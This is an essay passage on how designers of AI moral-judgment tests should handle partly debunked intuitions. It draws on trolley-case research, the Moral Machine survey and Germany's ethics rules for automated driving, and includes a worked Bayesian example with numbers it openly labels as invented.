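None of these tests cites a debunking argument as its reason for calling a feature irrelevant, although the designers know some of the research that such arguments draw on. Nie and colleagues and Sauter and Schirmer both cite the 2009 experiments on personal force. Greene took those experiments as a reason to trust people's verdicts less, whereas the AI papers treat them as evidence that people care about personal force, and so as a reason to include it when comparing models with people. Sauter and Schirmer also mention evolutionary theories of loyalty to relatives, but they use them to predict that people will bend rules for their families, not to question whether they should.

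Shaw and colleagues come closest to a debunking argument. They cite experiments in which smells and noise change how people behave, and they call the same susceptibility in a model a bias. A debunker could likewise call it a bias when a person's generosity depends on the smell of baking. But Shaw and colleagues used the experiments to identify irrelevant features worth testing, and could have labelled the smell irrelevant without them. Berker similarly said that Greene's case against personal force rests on an armchair judgment.

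A test designer could try to defend the label "omission bias" with a debunking argument. The designer would explain why people judge acts more harshly than omissions, then argue that the explanation has nothing to do with right and wrong. Lee and colleagues instead rely on the psychological definition of the bias, and so adopt its assumption that the difference between acts and omissions doesn't matter morally.

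Test designers need a debunking argument only when they want to dismiss a feature that many people feel is relevant, and they mostly avoid such features. None of these tests pairs the pole case with the trapdoor case and requires the same verdict on both, so models aren't marked wrong over an open question. But a high score is then no evidence of how a model handles cases in which people's reactions conflict with what they say matters.

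## What should a test designer do with an intuition that is partly discredited?

A designer who wanted to test a disputed feature such as personal force would have to decide how much weight to give survey evidence that a debunking explanation has weakened. Better surveys would help, and two groups of researchers have proposed ways to screen people's intuitions before using them to guide AI systems.

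### Screening intuitions

Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, want AI systems to follow people's moral intuitions. They think these reflect people's core values better than passing preferences do, because confident judgments tend to stay the same over time. They would collect the intuitions in controlled experiments, because an experimenter can then correct for known biases:

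- *Framing.* Draw participants' attention to the way the wording of a problem can sway them.
- *Overconfidence.* Tell participants that the problem is controversial, or ask them to consider the opposite answer.
- *Hindsight.* Describe other ways in which events could have turned out, or add an expert's estimate of how likely the harm was.
- *Prejudice.* Make participants aware of possible sources of prejudice, or show them images that contradict a stereotype, such as pictures of admired African Americans.

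Some of these remedies are better supported than others. The evidence for the framing remedy comes from a study of opinions about climate change. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked academics to consider both sides of a trolley case, the order of the cases still affected their judgments just as much.

A bigger problem is that the remedies work only on biases already identified. To call an influence a bias is to assume that it shouldn't count, so critics may find the method circular. Cecchini and colleagues reply that some assumptions are unavoidable, and that the best ones to use are those that liberal democracy and scientific practice already accept. That is a good answer for race, since liberal democracies are committed to equal dignity, but they have no settled position on whether pushing a man is worse than dropping him through a trapdoor.

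In the proposal's next step, which is more useful here, researchers try to state reasons for the intuitions that remain and expose those reasons to criticism from colleagues, because people find faults more easily in others' arguments than in their own. Sometimes two opposing intuitions both survive. If neither comes from self-interest, prejudice or a systematic misreading of the facts, and compelling reasons support both, Cecchini and colleagues call this a "reasonable intuition conflict" and leave it to politics. One of their examples is marketing algorithms, where some people stress the freedom to trade personal data for benefits and others stress privacy.

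The intuition that pushing someone with a pole is worse than dropping him through a trapdoor would probably pass the filter, since recoiling from a shove is neither selfish nor prejudiced and doesn't come from misreading the story. It would then fail at the next step unless someone found a good reason for it.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose a similar procedure for public policy. The first step is to "launder" the survey data by checking that the answers don't depend on wording, order or mood, that participants understood the questions and had time to think, and that the sample represents the population.

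They would also use people's behavior to correct their stated views. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. This correction is risky for a moral test, because for a feature like dialect it would restore a prejudice that people disown.

Policymakers then compare the laundered preferences with the main moral theories. A preference gains weight with each theory that supports it, and they drop it if all or most reasonable theories reject it, however popular it is. Savulescu and colleagues try this out on the Moral Machine survey, using utilitarianism, contractualism and Kantian ethics. Their simplified version of contractualism favours the rule people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the accident. Kantian ethics, as they describe it, gives everyone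 equal dignity and rules out sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others.

| Preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Kantian ethics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Supports | Supports | Rejects | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save women before men | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Drop it |
| Save the young before the old | Supports | Probably supports, if the age gap is large | Rejects | Needs more deliberation |

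They add the condition about the age gap because of an earlier study in which participants chose which of two infants to save. Participants favoured an infant who would live much longer than the other, but they tended to prefer tossing a coin when the two would live to 40 and 41.

Personal force wasn't in the survey, but the procedure would probably drop the preference for trapdoors over poles even without a debunking explanation. A utilitarian ignores personal force. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be the man on the bridge or one of the five gains nothing from a rule that allows trapdoors and forbids poles. A Kantian would object to both methods because both use the man.

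The theories aren't entirely independent evidence, though. As Savulescu and colleagues admit, many and perhaps all of them rely on some intuitions, which in practice are those of a handful of philosophers. Savulescu and colleagues also have no procedure for handling a popular intuition that some theories support and others reject, such as the one about age.

### Why German cars may not spare the young

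On the Moral Machine website, visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed nearly 40 million of these decisions. Averaged over the other features of the accidents, the probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for larger groups over smaller ones were comparably strong.

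Germany had already decided otherwise. The ninth rule of its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) forbids any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. The transport minister had appointed the commission, whose fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen.

The commission can't have been rejecting the survey, which came out more than a year later. But parliament could have reconsidered after the survey and didn't. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), a 2021 law on driverless vehicles took account of the commission's findings and required that accident-avoidance systems give no extra weight to anyone because of such characteristics. The ban is still in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the official text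 of the Road Traffic Act, as amended in May 2026.

The main reason for the ban is human dignity. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge is asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person. He answers that cars shouldn't decide by a person's characteristics, because human dignity is inviolable. The commission also cites a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because this would reduce those sacrificed to mere instruments.

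But the commission accepts that programming a car to minimise the number of victims may be justifiable. It reasons that nobody knows in advance who will be in an accident, so a rule that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. It compares this with compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. A rule that favours the young does not lower everyone's risk equally, because it lowers their risk by raising that of the old.

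A supporter of the rule could answer that nearly everyone is young before being old, so the rule might benefit each of us over a whole lifetime. It wouldn't benefit people who are already old when it begins, but this argument still makes age a harder case than sex, since most women will never be men.

The commission argued directly that the preference for saving children is a bad basis for a rule. It didn't ask why people have that preference or suggest that it comes from an unreliable source, so none of this is a debunking argument. If the commission's argument is sound, it is evidence that age doesn't matter here, which even a perfect explanation of the preference couldn't provide.

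### How strong was the preference?

It is also doubtful whether the public wants cars to spare the young. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, point out that the Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a feature shouldn't count. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how carmakers should program cars. Half had to choose one group over the other, and the rest could also choose to treat both equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. About 80% chose equal treatment when the groups differed in age.

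The Moral Machine measured which features affect people's choices (revealed sensitivity), while Bigman and Gray came closer to measuring which features people say should matter (stated relevance). A character's sex affected people's choices, but when given the chance, nearly all of them said it shouldn't matter.

The Moral Machine researchers replied that the wording had made equal treatment attractive, because the other two options mentioned killing and this one mentioned only treating lives equally. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe it just as accurately. When Bigman and Gray tried a less flattering wording in a second study, the share who chose equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though most people still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and social status.

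The researchers also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors, who had moved sliders to show how much each feature should matter and could choose equality by setting a slider to the middle. People mostly chose equality on social status, although their earlier decisions had favoured high-status characters. They still clearly favoured the young on age. But each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own decisions, which may have nudged people towards repeating them.

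So the public's stated view supports a designer who lists social status as irrelevant. For age, the answer depends on how and where researchers ask. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Moral Machine's Eastern group of countries, which included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan.

### Does a feature that matters for people matter for machines?

In most of the surveys behind debunking arguments, respondents judge what a person may do. A designer who uses these surveys to judge an AI system's choices assumes that the same features count when a machine acts.

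Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested part of this assumption with 1,002 American adults. A runaway train is about to kill the four miners on board, and diverting it will kill one miner on a side track. Each participant read one of four versions, which differed in who acts and whose decision the participant had to judge:

| Whose decision | Permissible to divert | Should divert |
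|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly. Mentioning the engineers made people less willing to approve of the sacrifice, whether they were judging the robot or the engineers. The clearest difference was the 13-point gap between what the robot should do and what the engineers should program it to do (p = .001). The gaps in permissibility judgments were 8 or 9 points, with p-values between .027 and .053, so the true gaps could be a good deal smaller.

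Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. Programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, which people may find worse than a single decision. Or people may object to letting a machine make such decisions at all. The German commission made an argument like the first. It held that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. Courts make that judgment afterwards, in light of the particular circumstances, and the commission held that it can't be programmed in advance.

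A less flattering explanation is a framing effect. Readers presumably knew that repair robots don't program themselves, so the sentence about the engineers told them almost nothing new. If they would drop the distinction after seeing both versions of the robot, it would be a poor basis for a separate standard for machines.

The experiment changed who acts but kept the act the same, so we can't tell from it whether any particular feature of the act loses its relevance when the agent is a machine. The participants' written explanations, which an AI model sorted by theme, contain one hint that this may happen. The idea that killing is worse than letting die was the theme of 14.2% of explanations about the repairman and 12.0% of those about the engineers, but only 7.2% in each of the two groups that judged the robot. Chen and Xie treat this analysis as exploratory. If it holds up, people may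 care less about the difference between acts and omissions when a robot decides, and a test of omission bias would need to specify who is acting.

Without better data, a designer can ask what reason supports a feature and whether that reason applies to a machine. A parent may save her own child first because of their relationship. A rescue drone has no child, so it has no such reason, though a chatbot advising the parent might respect hers. If pushing matters because it shows that Joe is callous, a robot arm pushing the man doesn't show that the robot is callous. Greene defines personal force in terms of the agent's muscles, so his definition doesn't apply to a robot. A test case should therefore state whether the AI system is judging someone else's act, giving advice or choosing for itself.

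### A worked example with invented numbers

Screening may weaken an intuition without making it worthless. An example with probabilities makes it easier to see what a designer should do with such an intuition. All the numbers are invented.

A designer wants to know whether personal force makes a killing worse. Before looking at any surveys, she puts the probability at 30%, because she can't think of a reason it would but knows she might be missing one. Then she reads a survey in which people judge pushing more harshly than using a trapdoor. She thinks there was an 80% chance of this result if force matters and a 20% chance if it doesn't, so the result is four times as likely if force matters.

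To update, she converts her probability into odds, 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. Multiplying the odds by this ratio of 4 gives 1.71, which converts back to a probability of 1.71/(1 + 1.71) = 0.63. The survey has more than doubled her confidence that force matters.

She then finds a debunking explanation. Children learn that shoving hurts people, so they would grow up disliking it whether or not force mattered morally. She now thinks there was a 70% chance of the survey result even if force doesn't matter. The ratio falls from 0.8/0.2 = 4 to 0.8/0.7 = 1.14, and her probability that force matters falls to 0.33.

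If the explanation were complete, people would be just as likely to have the intuition whether or not the feature is morally relevant. The likelihood ratio would be 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the probability that the feature is relevant would go back to 0.30. It wouldn't go to zero, because the explanation removes the survey's support for relevance but isn't evidence against it.

Whether a 0.33 probability that force matters is low enough for the test designer to require invariance depends on how bad it is to penalise sound judgment compared with missing a bias. Suppose penalising sound judgment is three times as bad. If p is the probability that force matters, requiring invariance has an expected loss of 3p and not requiring it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Requiring it is better only if 3p < 1 − p, which means p < 0.25. At 0.33 the expected losses are 0.99 and 0.67, so she shouldn't require it.

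With a starting point of 0.30, no debunking explanation could take her below 0.25. She needs evidence that force doesn't matter, such as people withdrawing the distinction when they see the two cases side by side. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of this if force matters and a 75% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4, and observing this result would lower her probability that force matters from 0.33 to 0.16, which is below 0.25.

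| Evidence | Probability that force matters |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Survey | 0.63 |
| Survey, partly debunked | 0.33 |
| Survey, completely debunked | 0.30 |
| Survey, and people withdraw the verdict | 0.41 |
| Survey, partly debunked, and people withdraw the verdict | 0.16 |

Without the debunking explanation, the withdrawal would have lowered the probability only to 0.41, and she would have had no grounds for demanding invariance.

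The starting probability matters a great deal. A designer who began at 0.20 would reach 0.50 after the survey, and a complete debunking would return her to 0.20, which is below the threshold. She needs no evidence against the feature beyond her original doubt. This is another form of Berker's complaint, because the debunking explanation cancels the survey's evidence and her armchair opinion then decides the question.

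She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she started at 0.30 because she had imagined the pole and the trapdoor side by side and felt that they were alike, then learning that other people feel the same when they compare the cases is less informative than it looks. Similarly, a second survey of similar people wouldn't multiply the odds by another 4, because she could already predict what they would say.

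### Three labels

The designer doesn't have to choose between calling a feature relevant and calling it irrelevant. She can label a pair of cases in one of three ways:

- *Require invariance.* The pair becomes an invariance test.
- *Expect a change.* The pair becomes a directional test.
- *Record the difference without scoring it.* The designer runs the pair and reports how far the verdicts differ and in which direction, but the result doesn't affect the score.

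The test designer also needs a threshold for expecting a change. Suppose demanding a change that shouldn't happen is three times as bad as missing a system that ignores a relevant feature. By the same calculation, she should expect a change only if the probability that force matters is above 0.75. Between 0.25 and 0.75, she should record the difference.

So the survey alone, at 0.63, would not have justified expecting a change. The partial debunking nearly halved the probability, but the label stayed "record". Only the last row of the table justifies scoring the pair.

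To expect a feature to change a judge's verdict, the designer also needs to know the direction of the change. Among the academics Schwitzgebel and Cushman surveyed, more thought it better to harm someone face to face than thought it worse. Someone could be fairly sure that such a feature matters and still have no idea which way it should change a good judge's verdict.

How bad each mistake is should vary with the feature. For a defendant's race, missing a bias is probably much worse than wrongly demanding invariance. If it were three times as bad, the designer should demand invariance whenever the probability that race matters was below 0.75. Sometimes she doesn't need this calculation. A test of driving software for German roads should require invariance to age because the law does, whatever she thinks of the ethics. A test of how a chatbot discusses the same accidents might only record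 whether age changes its answers.

Recording the answers to a pair of cases without scoring them keeps the pair in the test, so a later designer with better evidence can score it. Developers may ignore whatever doesn't affect the score, however. The designer can also score consistency without deciding whether force matters. If a system's answers include the claim that it makes no difference how the man falls, but they condemn pushing him with a pole and approve of dropping him through a trapdoor, they contradict each other. Developers have reason to fix that even if moral philosophers never agree about pushing.

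### Guesses

An obvious objection is that the numbers are made up, and that writing them as decimals can make a guess look like a measurement. Nobody knows how likely a survey result would be if personal force mattered. Some people also doubt that there is a moral fact for the probability to be about, though they could read the probability as the designer's confidence that she would still count the feature after thinking it through.

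The designer can deal with some of this by checking how wrong her guesses would have to be to change the label. In the example, the label stays "require invariance" for any starting probability up to about 0.42. It also stays the same if wrongly demanding invariance is up to five times as bad as missing a bias. It changes if the debunking explanation is so much weaker than she thought that the survey result had less than about a 41% chance of occurring if force doesn't matter. She would do well to spend her time on that estimate, which is at least partly a question for psychologists. If modest changes to her guesses would change the label, she has a good reason to record the difference instead.

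This doesn't help if she has left something out, such as a good argument for the feature that she has never heard. It also doesn't stop her from choosing numbers that give the answer she wanted, though that would be harder if several people with different moral views wrote down their estimates before seeing the survey.

### Who gets to overrule the public?

Even if the numbers were right, it isn't clear that a test designer is entitled to overrule a majority. Savulescu and colleagues argue that in a liberal democracy a policy's legitimacy depends on the public having a role in making it. An unpopular policy can still be legitimate if, for instance, elected representatives passed it. But Savulescu and colleagues think that a policy's agreement with public preferences is at least some reason to choose it over another.

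The German rule on age does well by this standard. A minister appointed the commission, the commission published its reasons, and parliament, which answers to voters, then passed a law. The designer of an AI benchmark, who may work for a company or a university, usually has no such mandate. If developers train their systems to do well on her test, her list of irrelevant features could affect people in countries whose laws and opinions she has never considered.

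A designer who put the list to a vote might not learn the reasons behind people's answers. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare referendums with Savulescu's procedure and find that referendums often give crude results that don't capture people's reasons. The designer needs those reasons to decide what to hold fixed in her test cases. For example, people might want cars to save children because children have more life ahead of them, and a bare majority for "save the young" wouldn't tell her that. Savulescu's procedure can include citizens' juries, in which small groups of the public discuss a question at length before experts and policymakers take it up. The procedure now has a national programme in Singapore, which according to a notice posted by Bauer (2026) covers AI among other fields.

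That procedure is elaborate for a pair of sentences about a pole and a trapdoor. A designer could do a simpler version by publishing each label with her reasons and the survey results, and inviting people to challenge it. Awad and colleagues gave policymakers similar advice about age. They didn't think governments had to follow the survey, but warned that any government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child.

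Legitimacy is another reason not to leave everything to the majority. The Moral Machine's volunteers were mostly young and male, but Savulescu and colleagues are reassured because the sample was large and because men and women, or religious and secular people, mostly leaned the same way. But the women who chose to play may not be typical of women, and more volunteers wouldn't fix that. Surveys can also lend authority to a prejudice against people who had little say in the results. If many landlords are put off by a tenant's dialect, that gives the tenant no reason to accept their reaction as legitimate.
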